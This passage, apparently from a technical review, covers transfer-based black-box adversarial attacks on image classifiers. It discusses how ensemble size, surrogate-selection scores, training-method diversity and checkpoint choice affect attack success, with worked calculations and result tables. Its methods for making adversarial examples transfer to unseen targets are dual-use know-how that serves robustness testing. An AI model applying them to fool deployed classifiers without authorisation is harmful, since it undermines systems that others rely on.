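Disagreement between the models contributed little to the loss. With a squared-error loss, the average loss over a set of models is the loss of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. If the right answer is 1 and two models predict 0.2 and −0.6, the average loss is 1.6, of which 1.44 comes from the average prediction and 0.16 from the variance. In the experiments, too, the variance was about a tenth of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 it was about a hundredth when the researchers varied the number of models. The case for diverse surrogates therefore depends more on D than on this decomposition.

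### How much each extra surrogate adds

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested much larger ensembles on ImageNet. They collected 64 public classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The seven targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8, on 100 images and five wrong labels. Success followed a simple rule:

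success rate = α log N + C

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points, until success approaches 100%. If a doubling adds 8 points, the second surrogate adds all 8, but going from 32 surrogates to 64 adds an average of only a quarter of a point per surrogate. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C also varied with the attack settings and the chosen label.

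The rule holds only with a suitable attack. When Liu and colleagues averaged many surrogates' gradients in the ordinary momentum attack, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other out, and the attack eventually stalled. They avoided this with a method that favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

The ensembles were chosen at random, so these results don't directly show whether the quality of individual surrogates matters. It evidently matters in small ensembles, where Liu and colleagues report that success varied widely with the choice of models. A narrower spread in large ensembles would be little evidence that quality matters less there, because two random draws of 32 models from 64 share half their members on average, and there is only one possible ensemble of 64.

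A simple calculation suggests that quality should still count. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has an alignment of c with the target's, all the gradients have the same length, and the parts that don't align are unrelated from one surrogate to the next. The average of N gradients then has an alignment of

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/N)

With c = 0.2, the alignment rises from 0.20 for one surrogate to 0.38 for four and 0.63 for 16. With c = 0.3, four surrogates reach 0.53, about the same as nine or ten with c = 0.2. Real surrogates share some of their quirks, especially within a family, so adding more should help less than the formula implies.

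Maho and colleagues attacked xCiT-nano, a small transformer, adding randomly chosen surrogates one at a time, and saw negligible gains after about the fifth. All twenty together scored 0.47 on the scale where 0 matches a query-based attack and 1 matches a direct attack. An ensemble of three surrogates that they selected from the same twenty scored 0.56. If the query-based attack needed an average distortion of 10 and the direct attack 0.2, these scores would correspond to distortions of 5.4 and 4.5.

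The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Going from five surrogates to twenty is only two doublings, and the resulting change looks flat on a plot with a linear axis. Maho and colleagues also averaged the surrogates' raw class scores without protecting against conflicting gradients, and their comparison covers one target and one order of adding surrogates. Still, it is good evidence that a tester shouldn't assume more surrogates will make up for choosing them carelessly.

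### A score for choosing surrogates

Maho and colleagues selected those three surrogates with a score that combines two measurements:

score(s, t, x) = similarity(s, t) × quality(s, x)

To measure how similar a candidate surrogate is to the target, the tester shows 200 unmodified images to both models and estimates how much information the surrogate's labels give about the target's. Surrogates with the same accuracy can differ in similarity. Suppose the target and two surrogates are all 80% accurate on the 200 images. One surrogate makes exactly the target's 40 mistakes, with the same wrong labels, while the other makes its mistakes on 40 different images. The first agrees with the target on all 200 images and the second on only 120.

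However, the similarity between two models is the same in both directions, while adversarial examples often transfer better one way than the other. Selecting by similarity also assigns the same surrogate to every image, but Maho and colleagues found that even when one surrogate was clearly the best overall against a target, another did better on about 40% of the images.

The quality term is computed separately for each image and doesn't use the target. The tester computes an adversarial direction on surrogate s, measures how far the image must move along it to fool each of the other candidates, and takes the inverse of the average distance. If surrogate A's direction needs distortions of 4, 6 and 8 on three other models, its quality is 1/6. If B's needs 10, 12 and 14, its quality is 1/12. Multiplying these by similarities to the target of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B gives scores of 0.067 and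 0.05, so the tester would use A for this image even though B is more similar to the target.

The table shows the resulting transfer scores for three attacks. As before, the candidates exclude models with the target's architecture.

| Selection | One surrogate: DI | TAIG | DWP | Three surrogates: DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
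| Similarity only | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Quality only | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Best possible | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With DI, choosing surrogates by the combined score closes about four fifths of the gap between a random surrogate and the best one for each image. On the mouse image mentioned earlier, the selected surrogate needed a distortion of 8.1, fairly close to the 5.6 needed with the best surrogate.

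Most of this improvement comes from the quality term. Adding the 200 queries to the target raised the score for a single surrogate by only 0.02 or 0.03. A tester with no access to the target could therefore get nearly the same result by trying the candidates on each other. The choice of measure matters, though, because selecting by plain attack success rate scored −0.21 with DI, slightly worse than choosing at random. This fits Maho and colleagues' objection that a success rate can rate a surrogate highly because it needs large perturbations.

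Selection also made up for a weaker attack. Plain PGD, which wasn't designed for transfer, scored −0.01 on selected surrogates, better than any of the three specialised attacks did on a single random surrogate.

### Diversity of training and architecture

The main form of the bound from Yao and colleagues assumes that the target comes from the same population of models as the surrogates. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, object that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ too much in architecture and training to be treated as members of one population. Their bound adds a term for the difference between the surrogate and target populations. Nobody can calculate this term for an unknown target, but it gives a reason to include surrogates with different kinds of weakness.

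They sorted models into four groups by architecture (convolutional or transformer-like) and training (standard or adversarial). They fine-tuned five architectures, which together cover all four groups, for 40 epochs each and saved a surrogate after every epoch, for a total of 200. They used these surrogates to run untargeted attacks with a budget of 4 on 31 targets. They then removed one group of surrogates at a time. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, against targets from the removed group.

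| Group removed from the surrogates | All groups present | Group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 80.3 | 47.8 |
| Standard transformer-like | 42.6 | 35.2 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like | 20.2 | 16.6 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that training method matters more than architecture family. Removing surrogates with standard training had little effect on attacks against adversarially trained targets, and vice versa, whereas surrogates from one family usually improved attacks on another family with the same kind of training. They advise testers with few surrogates to mix training methods before mixing families.

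That advice makes most sense when the target may have defences. But for the standard convolutional target in the first row, removing the standard convolutional surrogates lowered transfer by 32.5 points, even though a standard vision transformer remained. A tester who already knows that the target is undefended should therefore probably mix families first.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the choice of architecture within each group matters little. Switching architectures usually changes the number of parameters too, so this is indirect evidence that a surrogate's size is unimportant in a diverse ensemble, but they didn't isolate size. One exception was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, which by itself did about as well as separate surrogates from the two standard groups.

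### Choosing checkpoints by the accuracy gap

An ensemble can also consist of checkpoints saved during a single training run. Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, select these by the accuracy gap:

gap = training accuracy − validation accuracy

The gap between training and validation accuracy measures overfitting, and a more accurate checkpoint can have a larger gap. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 73% of the training images and 70% of the validation images right, and a later one gets 90% and 76%. The later checkpoint is more accurate, but its gap is 14 points compared with 3, so Li and colleagues' method would select the earlier one.

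They weight each checkpoint in proportion to e^(−gap) and add checkpoints, starting with the highest weight, until they reach 98% of the total weight. With gaps of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, the weights would be 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03% of the total, so the rule works almost like a cut-off. They still use accuracy as a minimum, first discarding every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. Without this step, an untrained network would look ideal, since it does equally badly on both sets of images.

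In a test with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, adding checkpoints with small gaps improved transfer, but adding the last 40, which had the largest gaps, reduced it. The next table compares several sets of surrogates at a budget of 16. Success rates are percentages averaged over four targets of each kind.

| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four fully trained models, two of each kind | 52.4 | 37.6 |
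| 40 fine-tuned variants of one ResNet-18 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| Selected ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1 | 33.3 |
| Selected ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny checkpoints | 91.1 | 61.8 |

Most of the advantage over the four fully trained models doesn't depend on the accuracy gap. The fine-tuned variants from an older method, which doesn't use the gap, did nearly as well against convolutional targets. The four-model ensemble also computes far fewer gradients at each step. Against transformers, adding checkpoints from a second architecture helped far more than carefully selecting checkpoints from one, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' results for standard models.

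The gap may also be a proxy for how late a checkpoint comes in training. Checkpoints with large gaps tend to come late in the run, after Li and colleagues cut the learning rate, and Miller and Vosoughi had already found that late checkpoints transfer worse. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing checkpoints with small gaps to an equal number chosen only for being early.

### What the measurements require

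These measurements take extra data or computing, whereas a model's accuracy and parameter count are already published. The accuracy gap needs the training images, and selecting checkpoints by it needs a training run that saved them. Similarity needs the target's label for each of 200 images. The quality term needs the weights of every candidate. With 45 candidates, it also takes 45 attacks and 1,980 distance measurements per image, though the tester can reuse the results for any number of targets. Quality can also mislead if the candidates don't resemble the target. For example, a surrogate that does well against 44 standard models may do badly against an adversarially trained one.

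Someone testing their own classifier can skip these substitutes and try every surrogate on the target, but selecting and scoring surrogates on the same images exaggerates the selected surrogate's success rate. Suppose 45 surrogates all have a true success rate of 50% and the tester tries each on 100 images. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest-scoring surrogate will appear to succeed about 61% of the time. Choosing surrogates on one set of images and reporting their success on another avoids this bias.

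Maho and colleagues didn't compare their score with choosing the most accurate or the smallest candidate, so the benefit of measuring over reading the model's description remains unknown. A tester could find out without running new attacks, because the study's 48-model matrix already contains the transfer scores of the most accurate and the smallest eligible surrogate for each target. The average for each of these two choices could be compared with the 0.40 for measured selection.
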